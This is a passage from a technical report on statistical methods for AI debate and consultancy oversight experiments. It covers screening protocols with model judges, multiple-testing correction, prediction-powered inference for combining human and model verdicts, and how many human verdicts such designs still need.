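where s is the standard deviation of the true differences between candidates, e is the standard error of each measurement, and κ is now the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The bias grows with the number of candidates, and it shrinks quickly as the measurements become more precise.

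The formula also applies to the human stage. In the example, the four survivors' true effects have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If each human measurement has a standard error of 4 points, which is roughly what 100 independent verdicts give at 80% accuracy, the survivor with the highest human accuracy will appear 9.5 points better than the average protocol, but its expected true advantage is 6.8 points. Reporting all four survivors lets readers see that the winner was the best of four. A team that needs an unbiased figure for the winner can reserve some questions for a final human test of that protocol alone.

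The human stage uses new questions so that luck from the screening questions does not carry over. If people judged the same transcripts that had put a protocol on top, its lucky debates would count in its favour a second time. Using human judges also keeps the model judge's biases out of this stage.

Fresh data correct the estimate but do not by themselves lead to a better choice. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in a system's reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about six points. They also tried choosing on one half of the questions and accepting the winner only if it did better on the other half. Over whole runs, this did not produce better instructions than keeping those with the highest score. Splitting the questions also makes the measurements on each half less precise. In the two-stage design, the screen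 can use all its questions because a separate human sample provides the confirmation.

### Correcting for several human tests

Testing four protocols that survived screening, each at the 5% level, gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive if none of them has any effect and the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps this chance to at most 5%. The team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next smallest with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, only the first protocol passes, because 0.02 is larger than 0.0167. The correction is also valid when the tests are related, for example because they share a baseline.

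The team has to correct for the four human tests but not for the 20 protocols in the screen, because it chose the four without using any human verdicts. This no longer holds if the team changes the list after seeing early human results. Khan and colleagues reported two main human comparisons of debate with consultancy, with p = 0.001 for finished transcripts and p = 0.048 where the judge took part. Both pass Holm's correction, though the second does so narrowly.

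Sending fewer protocols on to human judges gives each one more verdicts but makes it more likely that the best protocol has been screened out. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) screened debate material with six models before testing 369 people. They found a significant pooled effect but no significant effect for any single subtype. A team that expects the same difficulty can make the pooled comparison its main hypothesis and treat the separate comparisons as exploratory.

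### Evidence from simulated participants

Behavioural scientists have tested far more simulated experiments against human results than oversight researchers have. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three language models. Each model reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but effects were typically two to three times as large as in the human studies. Where the original study found no significant effect, the models produced one 68–83% of the time.

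A screen that passes every protocol with a significant model effect could therefore be almost useless. Suppose that 5 of 20 protocols help people. If the screen passes 80% of the protocols that help and 80% of those that do not, both rates within the ranges found by Cui and colleagues, it would pass 4 of the 5 and 12 of the other 15. A quarter of the 16 protocols that pass would help people, the same share as before screening. Screening may work somewhat better than this, because some of the human studies may have missed real effects that show up in less noisy simulated data.

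The models did worse on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, and reproduced only 46–63% of them. This matters when screening for the protocol that works best with a particular group, such as judges who distrust mainstream science. Simulated survey respondents also tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, as Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

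Results are better when the aim is to predict which effects are larger. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.85. With a correlation that high, the models' first choice in the 20-protocol example would be worth 7.9 points instead of 4.7. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation in Cui and colleagues' replications at only about 0.5.

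The value for 20 versions of debate could be lower than either. The survey experiments covered many different messages and questions, and a high correlation is easier to reach when effects vary widely. Versions of one protocol may differ by only a few points. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, commenting on the version of the survey study later published in *Nature*, notes that GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A team could therefore ask a few researchers to rank its protocols before the screen and include those rankings in the selection rule.

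*Automated Social Science* (2024), by Manning and colleagues, compared a language model's predictions with the results of experiments on participants who were themselves simulated by a model. The model predicted 12 effects in four social scenarios, such as bargaining over a mug, and got the sign right for 10 of them. On average, its predictions were 13.2 times too large, or 5.3 times without the worst one. Hullman and colleagues cite the 10 correct signs in support of the view that models can predict the direction of human effects when these are not too close to zero. The signs are weaker evidence for that view than they would be if the participants had been human.

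### Should a screen use only the ranking?

Simulated effects are often too large, so one proposal is to use only their ranking. Multiplying every effect by three doesn't change the ranking, and the final estimate will come from people anyway.

Evidence for this approach comes from auctions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared how far people and models depart from theoretically optimal bids under different auction rules. The models' errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. People tend to bid too much in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, while most of the models that made errors there bid too little. But the rules that were harder for people were generally also harder for three large models without extended reasoning. Between people and GPT-4o, the rank correlation across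 five auction formats was 0.60, equivalent to eight of the ten pairs being in the same order. Shah and colleagues recommend using models to screen auction rules by order of difficulty, but not to predict the size or direction of human errors.

Even the order was unreliable for the other two models in the study. A small model made large errors and ranked the formats roughly in reverse. A reasoning model bid almost perfectly in the comparable formats, so there was little variation to rank. Very accurate model judges would have the same problem in a screen. If a judge is right 96% of the time after every protocol, the ranking will be mostly noise.

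Hullman and colleagues object that a ranking carries less information than it seems to. If human and model effects follow a joint normal distribution with r = 0.5, the models put a random pair of protocols in the human order only two-thirds of the time, compared with 82% of the time if r = 0.85. Protocols near the cut-off are also hard to separate. If the model effects in the example have a standard deviation of 5 points, fourth and fifth place will typically be less than one point apart, but with 400 questions the standard error of each accuracy is about two points. A sensible rule would treat such protocols as tied and choose between them at random.

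When two protocols differ only in a sentence of the judge's instructions, a ranking by models may not reflect how people would read the change. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models and people diverged when slight changes in wording greatly altered the meaning, even with a model trained on data from psychological experiments. They recommend checking models against human responses for every new application.

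A ranking from model judges is coarser than it looks, and researchers in each field can learn how much coarser only by comparing it with human data. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories routinely publish how they used models in the exploratory phase together with the final human results. Such records would gradually give oversight research the estimate of r it now lacks, but only if they include human judgments of some protocols that model screening eliminated.

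## Combining many model verdicts with a few human ones

A screen uses model verdicts only to choose protocols. The final estimate rests on human verdicts, and there are usually too few of them to make it precise. If 200 people each judge one debate and 86% are right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 91%. That is about as wide as debate's lead over consultancy with human judges, which has been about ten points. The team may well have thousands of model verdicts on the same protocol. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of machine predictions. The combined estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, but they make it more precise only if they are good enough. In an oversight experiment, the human verdicts are the trusted measurements, even when they are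 mistaken, and the model verdicts are the predictions.

### The estimator for one protocol

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses three averages: human accuracy on the calibration sample (the n transcripts that both people and the model have judged), the model's accuracy on those same n transcripts, and the model's accuracy on N other transcripts that no person has read.

If the model does better on the other transcripts than on the calibration sample, the calibration sample was probably a little harder than average, and people's score on it is probably a little too low. The estimate of human accuracy therefore moves up by a fraction λ of the gap:

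θ̂ = (mean of Y on the n) + λ × (mean of F on the N − mean of F on the n).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the model verdicts, and setting λ = 1 gives the original PPI, which adds the whole gap. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) chooses λ from the data, which it calls power tuning.

The model's bias cannot affect the average result. On the calibration sample, the expected value of Y is θ. The expected value of F is θ + b, where b is the model judge's bias, and it is θ + b on the other transcripts too. So for any fixed λ,

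E[θ̂] = θ + λ × ((θ + b) − (θ + b)) = θ.

In Khan and colleagues' debates, the model judge scored 12 points below people. Both of its averages would be 12 points too low, so the difference between them would not change. A judge that guessed at random would add noise but no bias. If the judge were always right, F would be 1 everywhere, so the correction would be zero and the team would be left with its human-only estimate.

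"Unbiased" here means correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment. An estimate from a single calibration sample can still be several points off, and Hullman and colleagues say that in their experience researchers often overlook this.

### Two hundred shared debates

Suppose people and a model have judged the same 200 debates, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
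|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 138 | 34 | 172 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

People were right in 172 of the 200 debates, or 86.0%, and the model in 148, or 74.0%. The model alone then judged 800 more debates from the same pool and was right in 612 of them, or 76.5%. With λ = 1, the estimate of human accuracy is

86.0 + (76.5 − 74.0) = 88.5%.

Adding 12 points to the model's 76.5%, the margin by which people beat it on the shared debates, gives the same figure. This estimate is unbiased, but its variance is about twice that of the human-only estimate, so the team would have done better to use the human verdicts alone.

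### The variance and the best weight

To find the variance, rewrite the estimate as the mean of Y − λF on the calibration sample plus λ times the mean of F on the other transcripts. These two parts come from different transcripts, so they are independent and their variances add:

V(λ) = Var(Y − λF)/n + λ² Var(F)/N.

Multiplying out the first term gives

V(λ) = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² (1 + n/N) Var(F)] / n.

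The middle term is the benefit of using the model, and it is large when people and the model tend to be right on the same transcripts. The last term is the noise that the model verdicts add, and it grows with the square of λ.

In the example, with variances from the 200 shared debates,

- Var(Y) = 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204
- Var(F) = 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924
- Cov(Y, F) = 138/200 − 0.86 × 0.74 = 0.0536
- 1 + n/N = 1 + 200/800 = 1.25

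At λ = 1 the model verdicts add more than twice as much noise as they remove, so the bracket rises from its human-only value of 0.1204 to 0.1204 − 0.1072 + 0.2405 = 0.2537, which is 2.1 times as large.

Setting the derivative of V(λ) to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) Var(F)).

Here it is 0.0536 / (1.25 × 0.1924), or about 0.22, and the estimate becomes 86.0 + 0.22 × 2.5, or about 86.6%. Putting λ* back into the variance gives

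V(λ*) = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)),

where ρ is the verdict correlation. The effective sample size, the number of independent human verdicts that would give the same precision, is therefore

n / (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)).

In the example ρ = 0.0536/√(0.1204 × 0.1924), or about 0.35, and the effective sample size is 200/0.901, or about 222. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance:

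| Weight on the model | Estimate (%) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (%) | Equivalent human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 86.0 | 2.5 | 81.2 to 90.8 | 200 |
| λ = 0.22 | 86.6 | 2.3 | 82.0 to 91.1 | 222 |
| λ = 1 | 88.5 | 3.6 | 81.5 to 95.5 | 95 |

Giving the model verdicts full weight loses as much precision as discarding more than half of the human ones. Treating the 800 model verdicts as if they were human would be worse, because it would give a narrow interval, from 73.6% to 79.4%, that does not overlap with the human-only one.

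The variance is a parabola in λ, so any weight between zero and twice the best weight gives a lower variance than λ = 0. In the example, the upper limit is about 0.45. For λ = 1 and a large N, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the condition for improvement as Var(F) < 2 Cov(Y, F). When people and the model are equally accurate, this requires ρ above 0.5. They were about equally accurate in the debates in Rahman and colleagues' study, but ρ was roughly 0.24, so the original version of PPI would probably have made that study's estimate less precise.

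### What the tuned estimate does with the verdicts

Because F can only be 0 or 1, there is a second way to reach 86.6%. In the calibration sample, people were right in 138 of the 148 debates that the model got right (93.2%) and in 34 of the 52 that it got wrong (65.4%). The model was right in 760 of all 1,000 debates and wrong in 240. If people's accuracy in each group stays the same, they would be right in about 709 of the 760 and 157 of the 240, or 866 in all. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and for right-or-wrong verdicts it is identical to PPI with the best λ.

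The difference between the two groups also determines the weight. People were 27.9 points more accurate on debates that the model got right than on those it got wrong. Each extra point of model accuracy therefore predicts only about 0.28 points of human accuracy, whereas λ = 1 would count it as a full point. Dividing 0.28 by 1.25, because the model's average on the 800 debates is itself an estimate, gives a weight of 0.22.

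Some sources give the best weight without the factor 1 + n/N because they compare the calibration sample with all 1,000 transcripts instead of the other 800. The model was right in 76.0% of the 1,000, so the gap is 2.0 points instead of 2.5, and 0.279 × 2.0 gives the same correction as 0.223 × 2.5. The PPI++ procedure differs slightly in that it estimates Var(F) from all 1,000 transcripts, which gives a weight of about 0.24 here and leaves the estimate at 86.6%.

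Estimating λ from the same human verdicts that go into the average introduces a slight bias. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) showed that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a remedy called cross-fitting. In the example, the team would split the 200 shared debates in half, estimate λ on one half and apply it to the other, swap the halves, and average the two results. This removes the bias, but with very few human verdicts the estimated λ can be so inaccurate that the human-only average is better.

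### From one protocol to the difference between two

A team can estimate the protocol effect δ by running the whole procedure once for debate and once for consultancy, then subtracting one estimate from the other. If the two protocols use different questions and different judges, the estimates are independent and their variances add. If each estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, the difference has a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval of about 6.5 points on either side.

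Each protocol needs its own calibration sample and its own correction. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that if the two samples are pooled to give one average correction for both protocols, the correction cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model judge scored 12 points below people in debate and 24 below in consultancy. With λ = 1 and samples of equal size, a pooled correction would add 18 points to both, raising debate from 76% to 94% and consultancy from 54% to 72%. The difference would still be 22 points, while people showed a difference of 10, and collecting more human verdicts would not fix this. Separate corrections of 12 and 24 points give 88% and 78%, matching the human results.

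Another shortcut is to use human verdicts where they exist and model verdicts elsewhere. Mozer also works out this method's bias. If people had judged a fifth of the transcripts under each protocol, four-fifths of the 12-point error would remain, and debate's lead would average 19.6 points.

The best λ may also differ between protocols. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people about as often as would be expected by chance, so the best λ there is close to zero. In debate, it would be about 0.24 with many model verdicts.

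A team can compare two protocols more precisely by using the same questions for both. Suppose people judge 200 questions in debate and the same 200 in consultancy, with a different person each time. Their verdicts are right under both protocols on 140 questions, only in debate on 32, only in consultancy on 12, and under neither on 16. Accuracy is then 86% in debate and 76% in consultancy. For each question, let ΔY be Y in debate minus Y in consultancy, which is 1, 0 or −1. Its mean is 10 points, its variance is 44/200 − 0.10² = 0.21, and the standard error of the mean is 3.2 points. With separate questions, the two variances would sum to 0.3028 and the standard error would be 3.9 points. Sharing the questions improves precision as much as collecting 44% more human verdicts would, without any help from a model, because questions that are hard under both protocols no longer add noise to the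 difference.

PPI works on these differences in the same way. With ΔF as the corresponding difference between model verdicts, the estimate is

δ̂ = (mean of ΔY on the n) + λ × (mean of ΔF on the N − mean of ΔF on the n),

and the best λ is Cov(ΔY, ΔF)/((1 + n/N) Var(ΔF)). The n and N now count questions instead of transcripts. If ΔY and ΔF have a correlation of 0.3 and the model judges 800 more questions under both protocols, the standard error falls from 3.2 to 3.1 points.

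The relevant correlation is between the two differences, ΔY and ΔF, and it may be much lower than ρ. A model judge could make errors on the same questions as people, giving a high ρ under each protocol, without its verdicts helping to predict which questions debate makes easier for people. A team planning this design should therefore estimate the correlation between the differences in a pilot instead of assuming that it equals ρ.

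There is an intermediate design in which people judge separate questions under the two protocols but the model judges one common set under both. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, provide estimators for it. With λ = 1 the variance is

Var(F in debate − F in consultancy)/N + Var(Y − F in debate)/n + Var(Y − F in consultancy)/n,

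where n is now the number of human verdicts per protocol. In their simulated experiment with 200 participants and 1,000 further cases that only the model predicted, the standard error was 0.133 with human data alone. It fell to about 0.104 when each case had a prediction for one condition only, and to about 0.097 when each had predictions for both. Those predictions were much better than model judges have been so far, since the simulation built in correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 with the human outcomes. With a weight as low as 0.22, the N transcripts that only the model judged contribute about 2% of the variance in the 200-debate example. It would hardly matter there whether the model's questions were shared.

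### When the correction is valid

The proof that PPI is unbiased depends on F having the same expected value on the calibration sample and on the other transcripts. The simplest way to ensure this is to produce all 1,000 transcripts first and then randomly select the 200 that people will read. If the experimenters pick debates that look interesting or easy to follow, both the human average and the gap between the model's two averages will partly reflect that choice. When people's chances of selection are unequal but known, weights can correct the resulting bias. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a version of PPI with such weights for population surveys.

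The model judge must also stay the same throughout. Mozer warns that companies update their language models without notice, so the model that judged the calibration sample in March may differ from the one that judges the other transcripts in June. Errors on the calibration sample would then be a poor guide to errors on the rest. Running the model on all 1,000 transcripts in one batch, with one prompt and in random order, avoids this problem.

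Protocols in which the judge asks questions need more care. The 200 calibration transcripts would contain questions from people and the other 800 questions from a model, so the two sets would not come from the same pool. A team could instead run the protocol with a model judge on all 1,000 questions, including the 200 that people had already judged. Rahman and colleagues reran their claims with a model in this way. F would then be the model's result on the same question in a different conversation. This probably lowers ρ, but the correction stays valid because F has the same meaning on both sets.

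The second assumption is that nobody has tuned the model judge on the calibration sample. If the team tries ten prompts and keeps the one that is most accurate on the 200 shared debates, the model's accuracy there might rise from 74% to 80% while staying at 76.5% on the rest. The gap would then change from +2.5 to −3.5 points and lower the estimate, although nothing about the human judges had changed. Solved examples in the judge's prompt cause the same problem if they come from the calibration sample. The team should choose prompts and examples using separate transcripts, such as those from a pilot. If it has none to spare, it could use cross-PPI, a variant Mozer points to, which trains the model on one part of the human data and applies it to another.

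Overlap between the questions and the model's original training data does less harm here. If the calibration sample is random, overlapping questions appear in both sets at the same rate, and their effect on F cancels. Hullman and colleagues require no overlap with the training data only for the uncorrected approach, validate then simulate.

The confidence interval also requires a human sample large enough for the normal approximation to be accurate. The formulas above assume that the human verdicts are independent, but they are not when each judge gives many verdicts.

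### Survey sampling and control variates

Survey statisticians have used the same estimators since the 1970s. They often know something about every member of a population, for example from a census, but can afford to interview only a few. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the difference estimator in 1976. It averages a prediction over the whole population and adds the average prediction error in the sample, which is PPI with λ = 1. The generalised regression estimator multiplies the prediction by a regression coefficient, which is PPI++ for a mean. Statisticians call a design two-phase if it collects a cheap measurement on many units and an expensive one on a random subset of them. An experiment with 1,000 model verdicts and 200 human ones is an example.

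Mozer argues that work on PPI has not fully acknowledged this ancestry. The original PPI paper did say that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator. It added a general method that also covers medians and regression coefficients and places no conditions on how the predictions arise. Mozer considers these extensions and the accompanying software real contributions, and wants PPI users to adopt older tools too, such as collecting more human measurements where the prediction errors vary most and comparing those errors between experimental conditions before trusting a difference between the conditions.

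The two traditions can give different intervals for the same data. A survey statistician would usually treat the 1,000 debates as a fixed collection and estimate how accurate people would be on them. Since people have already judged a fifth of these debates, the standard error in the example would fall from 2.3 to about 2.1 points. PPI treats the 1,000 debates as a sample from all the debates that the protocol could produce. Human accuracy θ is an average over all of those, so the wider interval is the right one for a claim about debate as a protocol.

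The approach also has roots in computer simulation. Someone who wants the average of a noisy quantity can subtract a related quantity, called a control variate, whose average is already known. This removes the noise the two share. Chaganty and colleagues used the idea to evaluate language systems in 2018, five years before the first PPI paper. They combined expensive crowdworker ratings of machine-written summaries and answers with cheap automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) note in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for right-or-wrong scores, the method is equivalent to PPI with a tuned weight.

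Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same automatic score can guarantee a lower variance than theirs. In practice, their method cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%. They also pointed out that the method depends on having many more automatic scores than human ones. This also follows from the formula for λ*, since the best weight shrinks towards zero as N does.

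One of their findings also bears on the choice between screening and PPI. On a question-answering task, ROUGE ranked whole systems much as people did, but its correlation with human ratings of individual answers was only 0.31. Over half of the distinct answers they examined were correct but had low ROUGE scores. Agreement on whole systems corresponds to the effect correlation r, and agreement on individual answers corresponds to the verdict correlation ρ. A model judge could therefore be good at picking out promising protocols but add little to the final estimate of human accuracy. The opposite can happen if a judge has a high ρ within every protocol but different biases across protocols. A team that plans to use a judge for both screening and PPI should measure r and ρ separately.

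PPI++ followed in late 2023. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic compared a tuned weight with λ = 0 and λ = 1 in simulations with 10,000 predictions. The tuned weight did about as well as λ = 1 when the predictions were very accurate, about as well as λ = 0 when they were poor, and clearly better than both at a medium level of noise.

### The mixed subjects design

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies PPI to experiments on people. It treats human participants as the gold standard and a language model's predictions of human behaviour as "potentially informative observations". The model predicts a person's response from a description of the person and their situation. The researcher also collects actual responses from a smaller group of real participants and has the model predict those responses too. How well these predictions match the actual responses determines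 how much weight the model's other predictions receive.

When planning an experiment, researchers no longer have to decide whether the model is good enough to replace people, because a poor model will receive a weight near zero. They do need to know how informative its predictions are, and Broska and colleagues define a PPI correlation to measure this. For a simple average, it has the same role as ρ above. Broska and colleagues use it to derive the effective sample size and a power analysis, which finds the best mix of human responses and cheaper model predictions for a given budget or level of precision.

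Van Loon and Kanopka's software does a similar calculation for the difference between two conditions. In one of their simulated examples, the budget is $5,000, a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on human data would pay for 1,000 participants and give a standard error of 0.060. The recommended mix is 970 participants plus two predictions for each of 7,500 further cases, which lowers the expected standard error to 0.043. Although the predictions in this example are highly accurate, 97% of the money still goes to human responses, because thousands of predictions cost no more than a few participants. Once the researcher has bought those predictions, only more human data will improve the estimate much.

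With real participants the benefit has been smaller. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula for a simple average, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, the same as in the 200-debate example.

Broska and colleagues use a model to predict what a person will do, whereas a model judge in an oversight experiment is usually asked to find the right answer. PPI allows either, because F can be any score that the team computes in the same way for every transcript. An experimenter could show the model the transcript and the answer key and ask how likely an ordinary reader is to be misled. A very accurate model judge's own verdicts add almost nothing to the estimate, but the same model might be able to recognise a false argument that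 people would find convincing. A team could use transcripts that people have already judged to test whether current models can do this well enough to raise the correlation with human verdicts.

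## How much human data these designs still need

Screening and prediction-powered inference both still require human verdicts. The number required depends mainly on how small an effect the team wants to detect, so the calculation starts with human verdicts alone.

### Human verdicts alone

The power of an experiment is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If human accuracy is θ₁ under one protocol and θ₂ under the other, each protocol then needs about

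n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂)] / (θ₁ − θ₂)²

independent verdicts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square bracket adds up the variances of a single verdict under each protocol, and the denominator is the square of the protocol effect. For the accuracies that Khan and colleagues measured, 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy,

n = 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.1716) / 0.10² ≈ 218.

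The comparison takes 436 verdicts in all, or about $2,400 at the roughly $5.40 that each verdict cost in their study.

Small effects are far more expensive to detect, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed. In the 20-protocol example, the version of debate that model judges ranked first had an expected lead of 4.7 points over the average version. To show that a protocol raises accuracy from 80% to 84.7%, a team would need about 1,030 verdicts per protocol, or about $11,000 for the two protocols.

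The required sample also grows as accuracy approaches 50%, where individual verdicts vary most. In the 2026 study with 507 participants, people were right 58% of the time after debate and 49% after consultancy. Detecting a real difference of that size takes about 480 verdicts per protocol. The study had 92 and 80 verdicts, so its power was only about 22%.

### What prediction-powered inference saves

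When the model has judged very many transcripts, PPI multiplies the required human sample size by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and model verdicts. The last two columns give the number of human verdicts needed per protocol, assuming ρ is the same for both.

| ρ | Multiplier | To tell 88% from 78% | To tell 84.7% from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 218 | 1,030 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 198 | 937 |
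| 0.5 | 1.33 | 164 | 773 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 111 | 525 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 41 | 196 |

Because the formula squares ρ, moderate correlations reduce the human sample only slightly. Halving it requires a ρ of 0.71. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o's verdicts had a correlation of about 0.24 with people's, which would reduce the number of human verdicts needed from 218 to about 205.

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased estimator that uses only the same human and model scores has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. Switching to another such estimator would therefore not help. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. An estimator that also used the text of the transcripts could do better.

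The saving is slightly smaller when the number of model verdicts is limited. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for how many human ratings are still needed when a model rates every item, based on the number a human-only study would need. If that number is 218 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 173 human verdicts for a total of 1,000 transcripts and about 164 for 10,000. Adding more model verdicts beyond that doesn't noticeably lower the figure.

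Extra model verdicts reduce the number of human ratings needed by more when the correlation is high. In one of Kim's examples, the target is the precision that 100 human ratings alone would give. Doubling the number of items that the model rates from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human ratings needed from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8.

A team can also have people rate more of the items on which the model predicts poorly. Suppose that ρ² is 0.8 in one half of 1,000 items and 0.3 in the other, and that the target is 200. The team needs about 101 human ratings if it spreads them evenly. With the best split it needs 94, about two-thirds of them in the half where the model predicts poorly. The largest saving Kim found from such a split was 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other.

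Changing the human part of the design can reduce the number of human verdicts needed more than adding a model can. In an earlier example, having people judge the same 200 questions under both protocols was equivalent to collecting 44% more human verdicts, compared with 33% more for PPI with ρ = 0.5. A team can do both, but the gain from PPI then depends on how well the model predicts the difference between the protocols on each question. If the team estimates each protocol's accuracy separately, it can still choose the two weights jointly to make the estimated difference as precise as possible. Dorner and colleagues give the formula but point out that, with three or more protocols, one protocol's estimated accuracy may change from one comparison to the next, and the comparisons may not give a consistent ranking.

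### How unequal accuracy limits the correlation

Two judges with different accuracies must sometimes disagree, and this puts a ceiling on ρ. Let h be human accuracy and p the accuracy of a yes-or-no proxy, with p between 0.5 and h. Both can be right on at most a share p of the transcripts, so Cov(Y, F) is at most p − hp, or p(1 − h). Squaring this and dividing by the two variances, h(1 − h) and p(1 − p), gives

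ρ² ≤ p(1 − h) / (h(1 − p)).

In Khan and colleagues' debates, the model judge was right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. These accuracies limit ρ² to 0.43 and the multiplier to 1.76. In consultancy, the accuracies were 54% and 78%, which limit the multiplier to about 1.5. If both multipliers reached their limits, the number of human verdicts needed per protocol would fall from 218 to about 137.

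This is a best case, in which people are right on every transcript that the model gets right. In the example with 200 shared debates, the accuracies of 74% and 86% allow a multiplier of up to 1.86, but the actual ρ of 0.35 gives only 1.14.

The same limit applies, with h and p exchanged, when the model is more accurate than people. In the 2026 study, Gemini 3 Flash judged 96% of the debates correctly and people judged 58% correctly. With those accuracies, the multiplier can be at most 1.06, even if every debate the model misjudges also misleads people. Once the model is as accurate as people, making it more accurate lowers the maximum multiplier.

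A model that reports a probability instead of a verdict can escape this limit. It may favour the right answer in every debate but give that answer a lower probability in the debates that mislead people. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares probabilities with yes-or-no labels in design-based supervised learning, a close relative of PPI, for estimating regression coefficients. Using probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6–12% on one dataset and 7–11% on another. On a third, with 150 labelled comments, the reduction ranged from nothing to 5.7%, depending on the model. These reductions are in addition to any from the yes-or-no labels.

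A team could also get a graded score by using the share of several model judges that choose the right answer, but adding judges may add little information because models tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested a panel of 32 models on three sets of questions about how one sentence relates to another. The whole panel was worth only about two independent votes. Replacing one or two of its most accurate members with less accurate but less similar models improved the panel. A team that builds a panel should therefore look for judges that make different mistakes.

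### How disagreement between people limits the correlation

Suppose that a model could work out, for every transcript, exactly what share q of readers would answer correctly. It still could not tell which of them would go wrong. The variance of a human verdict has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)].

Var(q) measures how much transcripts differ in difficulty. The other term measures disagreement between people who read the same transcript. A proxy that depends only on the transcript can predict the differences in difficulty but not the disagreement, so ρ² is at most Var(q)/Var(Y). This ratio is also the correlation between the verdicts of two randomly chosen people who read the same transcript.

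The limit can be severe. Suppose 95% of readers judge each debate in one half of the set correctly, and 65% judge each debate in the other half correctly. Human accuracy is then 80%, Var(q) is 0.15² = 0.0225 and Var(Y) is 0.16, so even a perfect predictor of q has a ρ² of only 0.14 and a multiplier of 1.16. There would be no limit if all readers agreed about every transcript. A team can find out how much readers agree under its own protocol by having two people read each transcript in a pilot.

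Yang (2026) derives a general version of this limit in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*. No predictor's expected squared error can be smaller than the variation among people in the same experimental condition. Yang also argues that well-calibrated models can replace human experiments in many prediction tasks. But those tasks require only the average response, and a model that predicts averages well may be no help in predicting single verdicts.

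People do not reliably give the same answers twice. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built a simulation of each. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

A proxy given information about the reader could exceed the limit, because some of the disagreement comes from differences in beliefs and knowledge. Persona prompts are an attempt to provide this information, and they raised agreement in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies but not in their debates.

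### The factor-two theorem

Dorner and colleagues also proved that, under one condition, model judgments can at most double the effective human sample. They were considering ordinary benchmarks, in which a new model answers questions and both experts and an older model mark the answers right or wrong. Let b be the share of answers that the experts mark as right and a the share on which the older model's mark agrees with theirs. If a is at least 0.5 but no larger than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2. The condition describes a judge that is no better at marking than the new model is at answering, which is usually the case when a company releases a model stronger than any existing judge.

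The team then calculated the largest possible multiplier from real scores. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they used one model's answers in place of the answer key to mark another model. The multiplier stayed below two except when leading models marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4 served as the judge. The multiplier came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model marked the weakest.

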